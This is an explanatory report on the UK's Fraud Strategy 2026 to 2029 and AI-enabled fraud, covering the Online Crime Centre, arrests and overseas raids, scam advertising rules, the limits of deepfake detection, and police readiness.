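The Home Office published the Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029 in March 2026, backed by more than £250 million. That is roughly £83 million a year, while fraud costs an estimated £14.4 billion a year. Under the heading "disrupt", the government wants to deprive fraudsters of the tools and services they rely on. "Safeguard" covers advice and protection for likely victims, and "respond" covers reporting, victim support, investigation and prosecution.

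Only a small part of the strategy deals with AI directly. The Home Office is working with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on a framework for detecting deepfakes, including forged documents and synthetic audio. In January 2026 the government hosted a Deepfake Detection Challenge, supported by Microsoft, where technical experts examined current and emerging threats. The Home Office also planned to trial an AI tool with the City of London Police and the NCA during 2026. The tool would automatically check websites for signs of fraud so that investigators could decide faster whether to request a site's removal.

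Some of the more general measures may do as much against AI-enabled fraud. The National Cyber Security Centre is promoting passkeys, which replace passwords and so leave customers with no password to type into a fake site, however convincing the AI-written email that led them there. From April 2029 the government will require electronic invoicing for VAT, which should make it harder to intercept a bill and change the bank details. Electronic invoicing would not have stopped the Arup fraud, in which the employee believed he was following orders from his finance chief.

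Phone companies already use AI against fraud. The Home Office (2026) announced in November that mobile networks had blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages in a year, and Virgin Media O2 said it was using AI to block 3 million calls a week. But in the same announcement, the Home Office also reported more than 15,000 cases of fraudsters posing as mobile providers so far in 2026, up 85 per cent. The number of blocked calls rises when criminals make more calls, so it can grow even while more people are being deceived.

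### How the Online Crime Centre should work

The strategy's main new body is the Online Crime Centre, which has £31 million in funding and is led by the Home Office and the NCA. It is meant to combine evidence that different organisations hold. In an investment fraud, the social media platform has the advert, the phone network has the calls and the bank has the payment, and each may have too little to recognise the crime. As security minister, Jarvis (2026) argued to Parliament in *Economic Crime Information Sharing* that an organisation with only its own data cannot spot criminal networks that work across sectors.

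The Home Office describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Police, intelligence agencies and companies in finance, telecoms, technology and cyber security supply data on websites, email addresses and phone numbers that criminals have used, and on how the criminals behave. The centre also works with Report Fraud.
2. Analysts combine the data and look for connections. A phone number in one victim's report might, for example, match the number behind dozens of social media accounts.
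3. The centre passes the results to whoever can act on them. A phone network can block calls, a bank can freeze an account, and a platform can restrict a profile. Fraudulent websites can be taken down, and investigators receive intelligence on the people responsible.

The Online Crime Centre depends on other organisations for the last step of enforcement. Jarvis (2026) wrote in *Internet: Fraud*, a parliamentary answer of April 2026, that the centre would "draw on existing enforcement powers". The centre can tell a bank that an account looks criminal, but the bank still has to decide whether it has grounds to freeze the account.

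The government's worked example is digital wallet fraud, in which criminals exploit weaknesses in the process for verifying new cards to add stolen card details to a payment app on a phone. They can then spend the money, or sell the loaded wallet, without triggering some of the bank's usual fraud controls. Each bank may see only that one customer has added one card to a phone, while the wallet provider may be able to see that the same phone holds cards in a dozen names. The centre would bring banks and wallet providers together to find the weakness, test a fix and persuade the industry to adopt it. It would also help take down the websites that sell stolen card details.

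This case has already led the NECC to issue an Amber Alert on digital wallets, after discussions with companies through the new centre, according to the National Crime Agency. An Ofcom secondee with the relevant technical knowledge led the work. The alert describes the criminals' methods so that financial firms can detect them, but a warning comes at an earlier stage than a tested fix. The fraud doesn't require AI, although a criminal might use AI-written phishing messages to collect the card details.

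An earlier case shows why the centre wants phone companies and platforms to share data. Thai police helped the NCA investigate a box of British SIM cards seized on the Thai border, apparently on its way to scam compounds. These are guarded sites where large numbers of people, many of them trafficked, carry out online fraud. Criminals use the cards to receive the passcodes needed to open social media accounts that look British. A phone network can disconnect a number, but any account already opened with it keeps working. The networks therefore shared the numbers with banks and platforms through the membership body Stop Scams UK, so that the platforms could find the accounts.

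### The centre's first eight months

The centre opened in April 2026 as planned. In December Lord Hanson, the minister for fraud, said it was "still developing" but had achieved "significant early successes". His example in Hanson (2026), *Economic Crime Plan launched*, was the sharing of 1,000 "signals" with technology companies through the Global Signal Exchange, which led to the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 websites. Such signals are details like suspect email and web addresses.

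If those numbers are right, each signal led to an average of 50 account removals, which is possible if one address exposes a whole network. But Hanson did not say how long the accounts had been active or how many victims they had reached. Earlier work may also have contributed to the result, since the National Crime Agency was already sharing suspect addresses with Google through the same exchange when the strategy came out in March. Neither total separates accounts and sites made with AI from the rest. Criminals who can easily generate new profiles may also soon replace the ones they lose.

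Legal uncertainty could limit how much data the centre receives. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes preventing crime and fraud a lawful basis for sharing data, but the Home Office acknowledges that uncertainties remain, particularly over sharing across borders and between private companies. This encourages companies to be cautious, because they risk breaking data protection law if they share too much but may face no penalty for sharing too little. When the government published the strategy, it asked for evidence on the barriers to sharing. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was also due to issue guidance.

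The NECC and eight large banks already share data on economic crime on a smaller scale, through a project called Data Fusion. Between July 2025 and the annual report, they sent law enforcement more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence. The NECC plans to add language models and other machine learning to the project. Extending it to phone networks and social media platforms will be harder because those companies hold different kinds of data and work under different rules.

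### Arrests in the UK

The NECC and the City of London Police run Operation Henhouse, an annual month of concentrated action against fraud. Every UK police force took part in the fifth, in February 2026, and the results were well above the previous year's:

| | Henhouse 4 (2025) | Henhouse 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 422 | 557 |
| Voluntary interviews | 155 | 172 |
| Cash and assets seized | £7.5 million | £18.1 million |
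| Account freezing orders | £3.9 million | £9 million |

These figures describe what the police did and do not show how the suspects committed fraud. An officer can arrest someone over a fake investment advert without establishing whether AI made it. Some of the arrests would probably have happened in another month without the campaign.

The NCA's wider count has the same gap. Agencies across the UK recorded 5,500 fraud disruptions in 2025/26, of which 616 had a major or moderate impact. The NCA led 94 of those 616, slightly fewer than the year before, and attributes the fall to doing more of its work through partners.

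Far fewer people reach court than commit fraud. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, when there were an estimated 4.15 million frauds against individuals. One offender may be responsible for hundreds of those frauds, but the gap is still very large. Prosecutors win about 82 per cent of the fraud cases they bring, so few people are sentenced because few cases are brought. The number of cases has fallen 56 per cent since 2015.

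James Babbage, then the NCA's director general for threats, said that open fraud investigations had risen 75 per cent and convictions 27 per cent over three years. This recovery since 2023 may have reversed only part of the earlier decline. Fraud cases take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average crime, so many of the people sentenced in 2025 must have committed their frauds before today's AI tools existed. The sentencing figures classify cases by offence, so they cannot show how often prosecutors proved the use of a deepfake or cloned voice.

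### Raids in India, Nigeria and Ghana

More than two-thirds of fraud cases have an international element, and British police cannot raid a building in another country. The NCA therefore supplies intelligence to local forces, often with help from an American technology company.

The Indian case took 18 months. Callers at a centre in Uttar Pradesh posed as Microsoft employees, and Microsoft gave the NCA intelligence that the agency matched with more than 100 reports from British victims, who had lost more than £390,000 in total. India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided the centre in July 2025 and arrested two key suspects. The Nigerian authorities moved much faster. Intelligence from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, led to an address, and police raided it within days, in January 2026, and arrested seven men. They are accused of using bogus social media accounts to pose as cryptocurrency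 traders.

The biggest operation came in October 2026, when the NCA hosted 15 law enforcement agencies and 15 companies in London for four days. The agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports almost 30 arrests, mainly in Ghana and Nigeria, and the removal of 3.7 million online profiles and accounts. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) calls it the largest operation of its kind to date.

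*West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims 'rescued'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ghanaian police arrested 19 people at a compound outside Accra, seized 303 devices and found 117 people whom American officials described as trafficking victims. Officials identified more than $11 million that they might be able to freeze, but did not say how much they had frozen.

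The US Department of Justice attributed the 3.7 million removals to all the technology companies together, but a Meta representative gave the same number for Facebook and Instagram alone. Either the other companies removed comparatively little, or one of the descriptions is wrong. There were about 130,000 removals for every arrest, but the total includes pages and groups as well as accounts, and a single criminal may run thousands of accounts.

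Nobody yet knows how many of the compounds' victims were British. Nick Sharp, the NCA's deputy director for fraud, said that forensic work on the seized devices was continuing. That work might also reveal whether the groups used AI. Their known schemes included cryptocurrency investment fraud and posing as police officers, both of which are possible without AI, though it could help.

Arrests abroad can also move the problem elsewhere. The Home Office says scam compounds move within or between countries to evade crackdowns, and police have discovered one on the Isle of Man. The Home Office's response is to cover more countries, and Britain has signed agreements on fraud with Nigeria, Vietnam, Cambodia and, in November 2026, Ghana. *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026) describes a memorandum under which British and American authorities will run parallel investigations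 and discuss which country should bring each case.

Sanctions can reach owners whom police cannot arrest. In October 2025 Britain and the United States sanctioned the Prince Group network over scam centres in Cambodia, and Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million. All these measures work best against large organisations with buildings, staff and assets. A group that replaced most of its workers with AI would be harder to find and would have less to seize.

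### Adverts that the law does not yet cover

Fake celebrity adverts are among the most visible uses of AI in fraud, but the main legal duty to stop them is not yet in force. Since March 2025 the Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with fraudulent posts by users. A separate duty on paid adverts should take effect in 2027 for services that Ofcom designates. Until then, the existing duty covers a deepfake video that a criminal posts, but not the same video shown as a paid advert.

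Ofcom will be able to fine companies that break the rules up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A large penalty may be necessary because platforms earn money from scam adverts. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about $16 billion of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta disputes the figure and says scams damage the trust on which its advertising depends. It aims to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent.

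Even after 2027, the duty will leave out much of "programmatic" advertising, in which software auctions the space on a web page while the page loads. The publisher may know nothing about the winning bidder, and buyers face few identity checks. Criminals also use "cloaking", which shows a harmless page to security software and the fraudulent one to the victim, so a deepfake detector may never receive the video.

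For now, the government is relying on a partnership with the Internet Advertising Bureau UK, an industry body, which is due to report to ministers in early 2027. Ministers promise to legislate within this Parliament if the partnership and market incentives are not enough. Programmatic adverts could therefore remain outside the duty for several more years.

### Detecting deepfakes, and proving what is real

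Even a good deepfake detector is hard to use at scale, because most of what it examines is genuine. Suppose a bank receives a million applications, of which 1,000 include a deepfake, and its software catches 95 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine applications. It would flag 950 fraudulent applications and 9,990 genuine ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged applications would be fraudulent. The bank could make the software less sensitive, but then more fakes would get through.

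Detectors also become outdated, since software trained on existing fakes may miss those made with a newer method. The Home Office accepts that defensive measures rarely stop criminals for long, so it keeps testing detection tools against new techniques. These tests can show when a tool has stopped working, but they cannot guarantee that a replacement is ready.

Deepfakes could also cause problems in court, where fraud cases often depend on recorded calls, messages and documents. Now that anyone can clone a voice, a defendant can claim that a genuine recording is fake, and a dishonest witness can produce a fake one. The prosecution may then have to show who made a recording, which device stored it and whether phone or bank records support it. A detector's estimate that a recording is probably genuine would help, but would not be proof beyond reasonable doubt.

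Extra work of this kind would slow cases that already take nearly two years to reach a charge. The government plans to simplify disclosure, in which prosecutors review evidence and share it with the defence, and to have judges try the most complex fraud cases without a jury. A judge may be better able than a jury to follow technical evidence about a disputed recording, but would still need that evidence. Jonathan Fisher KC has also reviewed for the government the barriers to investigating and prosecuting fraud. In April 2026 ministers had his report, *Fraud in the Digital Age*, but had not published it.

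### Are the police equipped for AI?

In 2025, a year before the strategy, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published *AI and Serious Online Crime*. The paper found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child abuse material. It concluded that British law enforcement was "not adequately equipped" to prevent, disrupt or investigate such crime, the technology news site The Stack reported. It said legislation might deter criminals in the long term, but called for the police to adopt AI quickly.

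Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a proposed AI Crime Taskforce within the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit. The taskforce would coordinate the national response, collect data on criminals' adoption of AI and keep a database of the tools they use.

The NCA welcomed the attention to the issue and told The Stack it would closely examine the recommendations, but did not commit to a taskforce. It pointed out that its director Alex Murray was also the first national policing lead for AI. He was overseeing a strategy to tackle criminals' use of AI and to use AI in police work.

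The Online Crime Centre now does part of the job proposed in the Turing paper, since it pools data from many organisations and sits partly under the NCA. But its remit is online fraud and high-volume cyber crime, whatever tools the criminals use. A database of AI tools would instead let investigators record what they found on seized devices, which would be better evidence of AI use than a victim's suspicion.

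### Moving fraud to a National Police Service

The planned National Police Service will take overall responsibility for fraud, economic crime and cyber crime. The Home Office expects this to clarify roles and make the direction of cases more effective. At present, a case can stall at each handover between the City of London Police, the NECC and local forces.

The future of the City of London Police's specialist work is less certain. The Home Office praises the force's expertise and has left two options open, pending an independent review of how police forces are organised. Report Fraud and the specialist units could move to the new service, or the City force could keep running them under the new service's direction.

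A full transfer would put reporting, intelligence and national investigations under one command. It would also move a reporting service that opened only in December 2025, and some staff might choose not to follow. Leaving the units in place would avoid that disruption but keep one of the handovers. Either way, the new service will need to keep recording mentions of AI the way Report Fraud does, because a change in method would break the only published series on AI-enabled fraud after a few years.
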